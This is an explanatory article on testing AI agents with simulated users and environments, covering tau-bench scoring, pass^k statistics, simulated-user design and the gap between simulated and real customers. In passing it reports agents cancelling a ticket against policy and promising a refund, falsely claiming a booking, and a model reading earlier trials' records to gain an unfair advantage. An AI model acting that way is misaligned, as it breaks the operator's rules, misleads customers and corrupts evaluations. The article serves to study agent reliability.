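# Testing autonomous agents in simulated scenarios with varied users and changing conditions

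## The parts of a simulated test and the four kinds of scenario set

Simulation testing of an AI agent means running the agent on invented tasks before it acts for real people. A program plays the customer, and copies of a company's databases and tools replace the real ones. The agents that need this testing usually run on a language model, which produces text and can also issue commands to other software, so they can cancel a flight or refund an order with nobody checking first. In a simulation, a wrong cancellation harms no one. Testers can also repeat a task with a vaguer customer or a fuller plane to see whether the agent still finishes the job when people or conditions differ from what its designers expected.

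The method grew out of earlier work on dialogue systems and automated vehicles. Researchers who built dialogue systems, such as phone lines that sell tickets by voice, needed more conversations than they could pay people to hold, so they wrote programs to play the caller. According to *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), the early programs followed rigid rules, while newer ones use language models, which talk more freely but tend to be too cooperative. For automated vehicles, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers and explains that road driving cannot establish whether a car is safe because the number of situations it may meet is virtually infinite. Engineers therefore define the conditions the car should be able to handle, called its operational design domain, and search within them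 for critical scenarios, the ones that carry a risk of harm. Agent testers must also choose which situations to test, though theirs involve customers rather than traffic.

### One rebooking and the words for its parts

In an invented case close to tasks in real tests, an airline's support agent is helping a traveller who bought a basic economy ticket eighteen hours ago and now needs to fly a day later. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets, but it refunds tickets cancelled within 24 hours of purchase. So the agent plans to verify the traveller's identity, read the fare rules, cancel the old booking and book the new flight.

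That sequence is the agent's *plan*, whether the agent writes it out beforehand or revises it along the way. The *agent* is the whole system that pursues the traveller's goal over several steps by sending messages and calling tools, which are commands such as "search flights" or "cancel reservation". The system consists of the language model and the software around it, which carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, points out that testers always evaluate the two together.

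The *environment* is everything the agent acts on: the booking database, the tools, and outside events such as another customer taking the last seat. The *simulated user* plays the traveller and is usually a second language model working from a written brief that the agent never sees. A *scenario* defines one test by specifying the user's goal and behaviour, the environment's starting state, any events during the run, and the check for success. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) formally defines a task as a description, an initial state, a set of tools, and a verifier that takes the states before and after the run and returns 1 or 0. A test with a simulated user must also specify how that user behaves.

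A *rollout* is one complete run of the agent through a scenario, and a *trajectory* is the record of the rollout's messages, tool calls and results. The *outcome check* is the rule or judge that decides whether the rollout succeeded. The *scenario suite* is the full collection of scenarios, and a *scenario set* is a part of the suite that testers build for one purpose.

The rebooking plan can fail in several ways. If the agent cancels before looking for a seat on the later flight, and that flight is full, the traveller ends up with no ticket. If the traveller gives the wrong booking code, the agent may never get past the identity check. A traveller who takes more than 24 hours to decide loses the right to cancel, which the plan depends on. A tester who simulated only one decisive traveller and a half-empty plane would see none of these failures.

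Sources use different terms. Anthropic's engineers write "task" for a scenario, "trial" for a rollout, "transcript" for a trajectory and "grader" for an outcome check. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior*, the manual for a commercial version of the same design, uses "eval case" and "trace". An eval case consists of the user's first message and a hidden "conversation plan" for the simulated user, which holds the user's goal and answers to likely questions. The product can generate eval cases from the agent's own instructions and tool list, so a company can start testing without customer data. By default it stops each conversation after five turns, which would barely be enough for the rebooking.

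### How tau-bench decides that an agent succeeded

Most later tests follow the design of tau-bench (also written τ-bench), a benchmark that the customer-service software company Sierra released in June 2024 (Sierra, *𝜏³-Bench*, the announcement of the third version). Sierra designed the databases and tools by hand, used language models to help fill the databases, and then wrote and checked the user scenarios by hand. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as returning a delivered order, and 50 airline tasks (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*).

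In each rollout, the simulated user starts with a written goal, and the agent starts with a policy document and a set of tools. The agent has to get the details from the user, look things up, and make whatever changes the policy permits. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final state of the database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the user needed.

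OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* shows most clearly how a simulated test is scored. It is a results page from a company that relays requests to many providers' models and runs the airline tasks of tau2-bench, the 2025 successor to tau-bench, on them. The checker replays the correct tool calls on a fresh database and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the database's entire contents. It compares this with the hash of the database that the agent left behind, then looks for each required string in the agent's messages. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product, so the task scores zero if either check fails. In one rollout, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly downgraded five reservations but scored zero because it told the customer that this had saved $14,965, when the correct figure was $23,553.

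Comparing databases can catch false claims that reading the agent's messages would miss. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists, a case Anthropic's engineers use to distinguish the transcript from the outcome. Comparing databases also lets the agent choose how to complete the task. The same engineers tried checking for particular tool calls in a particular order, but found these tests too brittle because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers had not thought of.

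But some steps, such as verifying a traveller's identity, don't change the database. A rebooking agent that cancelled a ticket without checking who was asking would therefore pass a test that only compares database states. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent catches this omission by separately checking that the agent called the identity-verification tool. Comparing states is also weak for tasks where the agent should refuse, because the correct database is then the unchanged one. OpenRouter acknowledges that an agent that refused every request would pass all of these tasks.

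The check can also wrongly fail an agent. On OpenRouter's airline tasks, an agent that gives the savings as "$23,552.50" fails because the checker looks for the string "23553". Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "failed" a tau2-bench booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the official solution. Whether that should count as a failure depends on whether the airline would have objected, which comparing hashes cannot show.

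### Repeated rollouts: pass@k and pass^k

Language models give varying outputs, so the same agent can pass a scenario in one run and fail it in the next. In one of OpenRouter's tasks, a customer wants to cancel an uninsured basic economy ticket bought more than a day earlier, which the policy forbids. In one run, gpt-4o-mini cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another, it cited the rule and refused. Either run alone would have led a tester to the wrong conclusion about the agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published results too often rest on a single run of each task, and that authors rarely state how many runs they made.

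Two measures summarise repeated rollouts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass-hat-k") is the probability that all k succeed. If every rollout succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three rollouts, this agent has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 42% chance of succeeding every time. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

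Which measure matters depends on whether failed attempts harm the user. A programmer who asks for four drafts of a function can throw three away, so pass@4 fits how the tool is used. An airline's customers cannot choose among rollouts, so if the agent cancels a traveller's ticket and then fails to book another, the traveller is not helped by the fact that it would have succeeded on a second try.

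Testers estimate both quantities from a limited number of rollouts. Suppose an agent runs a scenario n times and succeeds c times. The estimators consider every way of picking k of the n rollouts and count the share of picks with at least one success, or with nothing but successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

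The benchmark's score is the average over all its scenarios. If the rebooking agent succeeds in four of five rollouts (n = 5, c = 4), its mean success rate is 0.8. For k = 4, there are five ways to pick four of the five rollouts. Every pick contains a success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1. Only one pick leaves out the failed rollout, so the estimate of pass^4 is 1/5, or 0.2.

The estimate is 0.2 rather than 0.8 to the fourth power, which is 0.41, because raising an observed success rate to a power gives an estimate that is biased upwards. For an agent whose true rate is 0.8, five rollouts all succeed with probability 0.33, and exactly four succeed with probability 0.41. The estimator gives 1 in the first case, 0.2 in the second and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.41, the correct value. Taking c/n to the fourth power would average 0.52. With five rollouts, the estimate for one scenario can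 only be 0, 0.2 or 1, so it means little until testers average over many scenarios or run each one more often. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) accordingly separates how much an agent's behaviour varies from how precisely a benchmark has measured it.

Differences in difficulty between scenarios also affect pass^k. An agent that always succeeds on half the scenarios and never on the rest has the same mean success rate, 0.5, as an agent that succeeds half the time on every scenario, but its pass^8 is 0.5 rather than 0.004. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when rollouts share some hidden condition that affects success, pass^k is at least as large as the mean success rate to the power k. A large gap between the two is a reason to look for what the rollouts have in common. Sometimes this is the difficulty of the task, but it can also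 be information leaking between rollouts. Anthropic's engineers found their model Claude reading the records of earlier trials on some tasks, which gave it an unfair advantage, and they advise starting every rollout from a clean environment.

Sierra's researchers introduced pass^k with tau-bench, and their first results showed why it was needed. In 2024 gpt-4o, then one of the strongest models available, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail domain was below 25%. Scores have since risen. On 20 November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.1, by then no longer a new model, had the top score in OpenRouter's airline runs, at 80.0%.

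Flaws in the test may account for part of the missing fifth, which OpenRouter interprets as room for models to improve. The first 39 entries on OpenRouter's list are within five points of one another, roughly as one would expect if the same flawed tasks or clumsy simulated user were lowering all their scores. OpenRouter has seen the simulated user end conversations early and leak its hidden instructions. Seshadri and colleagues changed gpt-4o's retail score by almost nine points just by using a different model to play the customer.

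Many of the original tasks had flaws. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline domain, part of a university leaderboard for agents, keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. The other 24 had wrong answer keys, keys that broke the airline's own policy, ambiguous descriptions, or travel dates already in the past. Sierra has since corrected many of the tasks. The best agent on the cleaned set scores 83.1%, so even the best agent fails some valid tasks.

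### Four questions about one space of users and conditions

A score also depends on which scenarios are in the suite. No suite can include every combination of a traveller who might ask for the rebooking and a state the airline's systems might be in at the time. Testers therefore select scenarios in four ways, depending on what they want to find out.

A *best-case set* pairs a cooperative user with stable conditions. The traveller has the booking code ready, the later flight has seats, and every tool works. An agent that fails here has a broken plan, so there is little point in testing it on anything harder. An *average-case set* samples or weights scenarios to match ordinary use, and its score estimates how often the agent will succeed in service. A *worst-case set* contains difficult but legitimate users or conditions that the testers chose in advance, such as a traveller who mixes up two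 bookings or a flight that fills up halfway through the conversation. An *adversarial set* contains scenarios found by searching for ways to make a particular agent fail. Its contents depend on the agent, whereas testers can write a worst-case set before the agent exists. The same scenario may appear in more than one set, since some ordinary customers are difficult.

Testers who don't make this distinction tend to report a best case as if it were an average. *UserSWE* (2026) examined 13,530 sessions between people and coding agents. Most benchmarks simulate a user who writes clearly and understands the problem correctly, but only 19% of the real sessions began that way, and 0.24% stayed that way for eight consecutive turns on the same issue. In a direct comparison, three of the four agents scored higher with the idealised user, and the benefit varied considerably between agents, so simulating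 an ideal user can distort a ranking as well as raise the scores.

A small calculation shows how far apart the scores can lie for one and the same agent. Suppose the airline's customers fall into three types, with made-up shares and success rates:

| Traveller | Share of users | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Has the details ready and answers directly | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Answers vaguely or adds requests along the way | 0.25 | 0.80 |
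| Gives wrong details, then changes the request | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The best-case score is 0.95. The average is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.88. The worst-case score is 0.30. All three scores are correct, but an airline that saw only the best case or the average would not know that the agent fails seven times out of ten with one group of customers. Real differences between user types can also be large, though smaller than in this invented example. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) reports a spread of 15.8 percentage points in agent performance across eight kinds of simulated user.

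A fourth score, the mean over the worst-served tenth of users, lies between the average and the worst. Here that tenth is made up of all the difficult users, who are 5% of the total, and an equal number of vague travellers. The success rate is 0.30 for the difficult users and 0.80 for the vague travellers, so the score is 0.55. The measure comes from finance, where it is called conditional value at risk. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses it for agents, with the worst fifth as the default, alongside the minimum over all tested runs.

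That work ranks individual rollouts, however, and the choice of unit matters a lot when the outcome is only pass or fail. In the airline example, 12% of all rollouts fail, so the worst tenth of *rollouts* are all failures and score zero, regardless of how the agent does on the rest. Ranking *users* by their success rates avoids this loss of information.

Errors in the assumed share of each type also affect the scores differently. If the difficult type made up 15% of travellers, with ten percentage points fewer in the easy group, the average would drop from 0.88 to about 0.82 and the worst-tenth score from 0.55 to 0.30. The worst-case score would not change, because it doesn't depend on how common each type is. That makes it useful when the shares are unknown, but a poor guide to how much harm to expect. Among 10,000 travellers, the agent in the table fails 1,200. The difficult type accounts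 for 350 of these failures, and the easy type accounts for another 350 because it is so much more common.

The worst-case score has a weakness too, because it depends on how finely the testers divide customers into groups. The 0.30 is an average over everyone in the difficult group. If the success rate is 0.50 for half of them and 0.10 for the other half, a tester who splits the group into those halves will report a worst case of 0.10 for the same agent and customers.

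An adversarial search looks for failures at the level of single users and single phrasings. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs such a search on one tau-bench task at a time. A language model writes several sets of instructions for the simulated user. Sets that lower the agent's reward score higher, and the search reworks the highest-scoring ones into new variants. It might find a traveller of the difficult type, or even the easy type, whom the agent almost never manages to help. This would show that such a failure exists and give the developers a trajectory to study, but the failure rate would not predict how often the agent fails in general, because the search selects for failures.

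The failure counts against the agent only if the traveller still wants the new flight. An unrestricted search would soon find a customer who refuses to give a booking code, whom no agent could help. The simulated user therefore has to satisfy *goal preservation*, which means that even a difficult user keeps pursuing the assigned goal and gives the agent what it needs to reach that goal. The search in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* accepts users who are frustrated, cautious or confused, and penalises those who avoid making progress.

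## How a simulated user is built

A simulated user begins as a written brief. In tau2-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) divide the brief into the customer's reason for getting in touch, what the customer knows, what the customer doesn't know, and how to behave. In one airline scenario, the customer wants to take the same flight from Chicago to Philadelphia that they took earlier that month but doesn't know the flight number, so the agent has to look it up. The customer also wants a seat for a second passenger, unless the total is more than $500.

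An invented brief of this kind for the traveller who needs to fly a day later might read:

| Part of the brief | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason for contact | Needs to fly a day later than booked |
| Knows | Name and booking code |
| Doesn't know | What the fare rules allow |
| Instructions | Ask to move the flight. If the agent explains that the airline refunds tickets within 24 hours, agree to cancel and rebook. Pay at most $150 extra; otherwise keep the original ticket. |

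The brief goes into the prompt of the language model that plays the user, together with rules that apply to every scenario. In tau2-bench, the user model must write one message at a time, put the brief into its own words, and give details only when the agent asks for them. It must treat anything missing from the brief as unknown. The agent opens with a greeting, and the user model replies as the customer. The agent may then make several tool calls before it answers. The user model sees only the answer, which is added to the conversation in its prompt, and then writes the next message.

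In tau2-bench, the simulated user also ends the conversation, by adding a stop marker to a message once the goal is met. It uses a second marker when the agent transfers the customer to a human, and a third when the brief doesn't have enough information to continue. When the simulated user ends the conversation can greatly affect the result. In one retail rollout, the agent asked the customer to confirm a change to an order. The simulated user confirmed and put the stop marker in the same message, so the conversation closed before the agent could make the change.

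*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user much less freedom. The benchmark covers everyday apps such as email and shopping, and the agent contacts the user through a tool call when it needs information. The user's private facts are stored as question-and-answer pairs. In one task, the email address in the agent's instructions doesn't exist, and one of the pairs contains the correct address. Before replying, the model playing the user must decide which pair, if any, matches the agent's question. If none does, it deflects with something like "Please decide it yourself". These matches let a program check whether the agent asked for everything it needed. The drawback is that this user speaks only when the agent asks it something, so it can't interrupt or add a request during the task.

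### One prompted model, or a tracker and a writer

A single prompted model has three jobs at every turn: it tracks which parts of the goal are finished, plans what to raise next, and writes a message that sounds like a customer. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, express this design as

$$u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid G, H_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here G is the user's goal, H the conversation so far, a the agent's latest message and u the user's reply. The model has no separate record of progress, so in a long conversation it may forget the price limit or stop before raising its last request. The alternative is to keep an explicit state S, which a function Φ updates before the model writes anything:

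$$S_t = \Phi(S_{t-1}, G, H_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S_t, G, H_{t-1}, a_t)$$

The tracker, the planner and the writer could be three separate models, but the designs that Zheng and colleagues compare have at most two parts. In UGST, an earlier method, a tracker rewrites a summary of the user's progress at every turn, and a writer then produces the reply. In ARGUS, their own design, one controller handles both tracking and planning, and a writer words the reply.

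ARGUS adapts agenda-based simulation, an idea from 2007 in which a program keeps a stack of things the caller still has to deal with. A parser first splits the brief into a user profile and a list of tasks, and stores conditional instructions ("if the agent says this, do that") separately. The tasks go onto the stack. At each turn the controller can push a new item onto the top, pop a finished one off, modify an item, or wait.

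For the rebooking traveller, the stack starts with one item, "fly a day later". When the agent asks for the booking code, the controller pushes "give the code" on top, then removes it once the agent has accepted the code. If the agent says the new flight costs $210 more, the price condition applies and the controller changes the task to "keep the original ticket". If the agent only says it is checking, the controller waits. The writer receives the whole stack but normally deals with the top item, so it has the remaining tasks as context without raising them too early.

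A language model scored each design by applying twelve yes-or-no checks to each conversation, in four groups: faithfulness to the facts, obedience to the brief's rules, progress towards the goal, and format. A conversation passes a group only if it passes every check in it. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates, so one low rate reduces it sharply. On retail tasks, with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B simulating the user, plain prompting scored 73.1, UGST 63.1 and ARGUS 91.3. UGST did worse than plain prompting, which doesn't track the state, so tracking doesn't help by itself. UGST has the model rewrite the whole state as free text at every turn, which gives it many chances to make mistakes, whereas ARGUS allows only four operations.

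Part of the improvement came from better-organised instructions. Giving the plain simulator the same parsed goal and matching behaviour rules raised its retail score with a smaller Qwen model from 65.1 to 78.0, against 85.6 for ARGUS, so nearly two-thirds of the gain did not require the ARGUS stack. On airline tasks with Google's Gemma 3, however, the same changes lowered the plain score from 72.2 to 69.9, while ARGUS reached 80.9. With the largest Qwen model, ARGUS costs only about a cent per conversation, though that is about five times as much as plain prompting.

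Testers can also train a model to play the user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompted models are too cooperative as simulated users because they were trained to be helpful assistants. It instead trains a user model on the human side of real conversations. This model reasons before each message, but the agent sees only the message.

### Changing the manner while the task stays fixed

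A brief separates the task from the customer's behaviour, so testers can change one and keep the other. The simplest way to vary behaviour is to switch a named behaviour on or off. Phan and colleagues drew up thirteen behaviours from real conversations, including hiding the standard the user is judging by, repeatedly changing that standard, and refusing to answer clarifying questions. In training, they scored each conversation on whether the behaviour appeared, whether it came at a suitable moment and sounded natural, and whether it fitted the task. For example, a user who withholds a fact must have that fact to withhold.

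*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses numbers instead of switches. Each simulated user has a score from 0 to 1 on each of the five traits of a standard personality model: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The system turns each score into prompt text. For example, agreeableness below 0.2 becomes "competitive, skeptical, challenging", and above 0.8 it becomes "highly accommodating, conflict-averse". Numeric scores make it easy to generate hundreds of users by sampling from a chosen distribution. But the language model receives only the text, which has five levels per trait, so different scores within the same level produce the same description.

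In one experiment, a customer-support agent handled the same tasks with impatient, analytical, aggressive and anxious customers. The agent completed a payment in three steps for the impatient customer, but used all fifteen allowed steps with the anxious one, who kept asking for clarification. These comparisons rest on one run per pairing of task and customer. An LLM judge failed the agent for how it handled the impatient customer's request for recent transactions, yet the agent reached the goal in all sixteen reruns with a different model playing the customer. The judge was scoring the quality of the conversation, so the two results don't contradict each other, but only the reruns measure how reliably the agent completes the task.

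Testers can also change what the user is able to do. In the telecom part of tau2-bench, the customer has a broken phone connection and the agent can't operate the phone. The simulated user has 30 tools for actions such as checking the signal or switching off airplane mode, and may use them only when the agent asks. Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks with no user and gave the agent all the tools. Having to work through the customer lowered the success rate of gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, by 18 percentage points, and that of o4-mini by 25. Part of the agent's difficulty was therefore in explaining the repair to someone else.

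The telecom users also come in an "easy" version, a patient office worker, and a "hard" one, an anxious retired librarian who is uneasy with technology. Agents tended to do better with the easy users. They did no better with users who had no personality description than with the hard ones, so leaving the personality out doesn't make a user easy. The comparison is rough because each task has only one randomly chosen personality, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

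### When a change of manner changes the goal

All these settings should change how a user behaves but not what the user wants. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that a setting can change both, an effect they call trait interference. They studied simulated users who browse pages of recommended films or CDs. Each user has a set of tastes and an activity level, which is meant to affect only how long the user keeps browsing. When the researchers raised the activity level from low to high and kept the tastes and pages the same, the users chose items further from their own tastes, even on pages that the less active versions had also seen.

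The effect was large enough to spoil the evaluation. In one simulator, with film data, the average satisfaction score rose from 3.18 to 7.44 when the simulated users became more active. When the researchers filled the lists with nine poor matches for every good one, active users still gave 6.51. A bad recommender tested on active users would therefore have beaten a good one tested on inactive users. Among the real users in the same film data, the more active ones gave lower ratings on average. To correct the problem, the researchers have the simulator compare each page with the user's history before the activity level can influence whether the user goes on.

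The same risk applies to an agent that rebooks flights, though this study did not test one. A model playing an "impatient" traveller may accept a $210 surcharge to end the conversation sooner. The tester would then conclude that the agent serves impatient customers badly, when in fact the simulated user had dropped its price limit. Zheng and colleagues saw simulated users give up their requirements in a similar way when an agent struggled with tool-using tasks.

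### How a simulator's mistake becomes the agent's score

Suppose the later flight costs $210 more than the original. Under the brief, the traveller should turn it down, so the database should end up unchanged. The agent quotes the price and asks for confirmation, and the simulated user mistakenly says yes, despite the $150 limit. The agent cancels the ticket, books the new flight and fails the outcome check, although it did what the customer asked. Barres and colleagues found a similar real case, in which a simulated user was supposed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable but agreed to a different flight instead.

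A leak has the opposite effect. The brief has to mention the 24-hour refund, because the simulated user needs to know what to agree to. Suppose now that the later flight costs only $90 more and the simulated user opens by asking the agent to cancel under the 24-hour rule and book tomorrow's flight. The agent does so and passes without having read the fare rules, because the simulated user supplied the plan.

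Zheng and colleagues measured the share of the agent's successes that came from conversations in which the simulated user failed at least one of the twelve checks. The share was between 48% and 61% with the older designs and 34% with ARGUS. Some checks concern only format, and failing them does not help the agent, so the share of undeserved successes is probably lower. Even so, a high success rate is poor evidence that the simulated user is working properly.

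### Measured error rates

Three groups have counted simulator errors by hand. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation against the general rules and the brief. They called an error critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task, and benign otherwise. *PIPA* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared every user message in 50 airline conversations from the original tau-bench with its instructions. Chen and colleagues judged whether a person with the same private facts would have given a similar reply.

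| Source and tasks | Model playing the user | Unit | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues, retail | gpt-4.1 | Errors in 50 conversations | 20 (40%), of which 6 critical (12%) |
| Barres and colleagues, airline | gpt-4.1 | Errors in 100 conversations | 47 (47%), of which 13 critical (13%) |
| Barres and colleagues, telecom | gpt-4.1 | Errors in 50 conversations | 8 (16%), of which 3 critical (6%) |
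| Kim, Singh and colleagues, airline | gpt-4o | Conversations that departed from the brief | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Chen and colleagues, everyday apps | GPT-5.5 | Replies | 4 of 312 (1.3%) |

The retail and telecom rows are the easiest to compare because the same people counted both in the same way. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the user's tools. A simulated user who has to check the phone before describing it has less opportunity to make things up. The types of error support this explanation, since in all eight telecom cases the user ended the conversation too early, and none involved an invented fact. The drop from 20 errors to 8 is unlikely to be chance, but the drop from 6 critical errors to 3 could easily be. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of critical telecom errors, which one caption gives as zero.

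Comparisons across the three groups are much less reliable. Of the 47 errors per 100 conversations in the higher airline rate, 19 were breaches of the turn-taking rules. Without those, the rate falls to 28, close to the 22 that Kim, Singh and colleagues found. Barres and colleagues also don't make clear whether one conversation could contribute two errors. If it could, fewer than 40% of the retail conversations contained an error.

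The 1.3% in AppWorld-UL is a rate per reply. It comes from 306 tasks that each needed one type of interaction, so the user replied about once per task. An airline conversation in the *PIPA* experiments lasted about eight turns. If every reply had a 1.3% chance of being wrong, about 10% of eight-reply conversations would contain an error. Length alone could explain a good part of the gap. The rest may come from the newer model or the simpler job, since picking the right answer from a short list is easier than following a page of conditional instructions.

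The split between critical and benign errors also overlooks errors that inflate the score. A leak that gives the agent the solution counts as benign because the task can still be completed, but it makes the score just as wrong as an omission would. Critical errors have a more predictable effect. If 12% of rollouts contain one, a perfect agent scores 88%. If the errors occur independently across rollouts, its pass^4 is 0.88 to the fourth power, or about 0.60, so the simulated user's errors make the agent look unreliable.

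### Checking that the user kept to the goal

Some checks on goal preservation can be done before any rollout. Chen and colleagues run a reference solution for each task, with the stored answers in place of the simulated user, and require it to pass the task's tests. Passing establishes that the simulated user has the facts the agent needs, but only the transcripts can show whether the model gives them to the agent.

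After a rollout, testers compare the conversation with the brief to check whether the simulated user raised every part of the goal, answered when asked, turned down what the brief rules out, and stopped only when nothing was left to do. A program can do some of this, for example by flagging a stop marker that arrives before the agent has made a change the user just confirmed. Testers check separately for leaks, because a simulated user can give everything away in the first message and still stay true to the goal.

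For most of these comparisons, testers rely on an LLM judge. Zheng and colleagues compared their judge with five of the paper's authors, who labelled 90 conversations. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge agreed with the people at 0.81 overall. That average includes easy checks, such as whether the user ended the conversation with the right marker, where agreement was 0.97. Agreement was only 0.50 on whether the user had followed the conditional instructions. The people agreed with one another no better on this question, at 0.46, so the question is hard. It is also the most important check in the rebooking example, where the price limit is a conditional instruction.

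The choice of judge could matter too. In the main ARGUS comparisons, Qwen3-235B was both the agent and the judge, and in some of them it also played the user. The researchers repeated the retail scoring with a DeepSeek model as judge, which agreed with Qwen3-235B on which of two designs was better 92% of the time. The ranking therefore seems sound, though both judges could have missed the same errors.

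Kim, Singh and colleagues found that an LLM judge missed many of the errors they had caught by reading. Their examples suggest why. One simulated user said, as instructed, that it didn't remember its reservation number, then made up several when the agent insisted. The judge could only tell that the numbers were made up by checking the brief. Another asked for particular seats and said nothing when the agent's summary left them out, so the judge would have had to notice that the user should have objected. In a third case, the brief gave the user's name without explaining that it was also the user ID, and the simulated user didn't work this out. The brief was at fault, but a judge that takes the brief as its standard will blame the user.

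## How closely simulated users match real ones

A simulated user can follow all of its instructions and still behave unlike a real customer. Two groups of researchers measured this difference, called the *simulation gap*, by hiring people to play the customers in tau-bench and comparing them with language models given the same tasks.

For the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States through a crowd-working site. Participants read a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, played the customer in a chat window, then filled in a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, so the researchers could also see how much people differ from one another. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent in the main comparison was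 always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

With people as customers, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. It did worse with four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to those models' trouble following a complicated brief, not to greater realism.

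### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six scores into a *User-Sim Index* (USI) from 0 to 100. Four of them describe the user's behaviour:

- *Communication style* (D1) covers the length, politeness and variety of the user's messages.
- *Information pattern* (D2) covers how much the user tells the agent, and how early.
- *Clarification* (D3) covers the user's questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
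- *Error reaction* (D4) covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach, such as "let's try my email instead".

A program counts each behaviour with word lists and text patterns. It then compares the simulator's value M on each measure m with the value H for people:

$$\text{Dice}_m = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M_m, H_m)}{M_m + H_m}$$

For example, gpt-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its turns and people did so in 15.3%, which gives 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 0.48, or a score of about 48. Only the ratio of the two values matters, so a simulator that does something in 3% of turns when people do it in 1% loses as many points as one that does it in 60% when people do it in 20%. A dimension's score is the average of the scores for its measures.

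The fifth score depends on whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty, which they define as the agent's average success rate across all the simulators. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the gap between the two success rates in each bin, averaged over the bins and weighted by the number of tasks:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

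Here |S_b| is the number of tasks in bin b, and N is the total across all five bins. Each gap counts as positive, so an overestimate on easy tasks can't cancel an underestimate on hard ones.

For the sixth score, the model playing the user fills in the same survey as the people, about the same conversations. "Eval" is 100 minus the average difference between their ratings, as a percentage of the scale. The index is the mean of all six:

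$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\bigr)$$

DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, ranked first among the 31 simulators. The human figures come from comparing the three groups of participants with one another, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling for a simulator.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
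| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcome calibration, 100(1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Survey ratings (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style and survey ratings account for about two-thirds of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7, and outcome calibration for only about 4%, so the index is a poor guide for a tester who mainly wants an accurate success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but an index of only 60.3. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but more than twice the calibration error, 0.172. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

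### What simulated customers do differently

People write shorter, blunter messages than the models that simulate them. They wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for gpt-4o. They also give less information at a time. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. gpt-4o wrote in full sentences and confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in a single message. It needed three turns, compared with eight for the person. Testing an agent only with gpt-4o as the customer doesn't show whether it can piece an order together from fragments.

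On clarification, some simulators express uncertainty more often than people do, and others less often. gpt-4o did so in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, did so in only 3.0%, and used expressions of certainty such as "definitely" about ten times as often as people.

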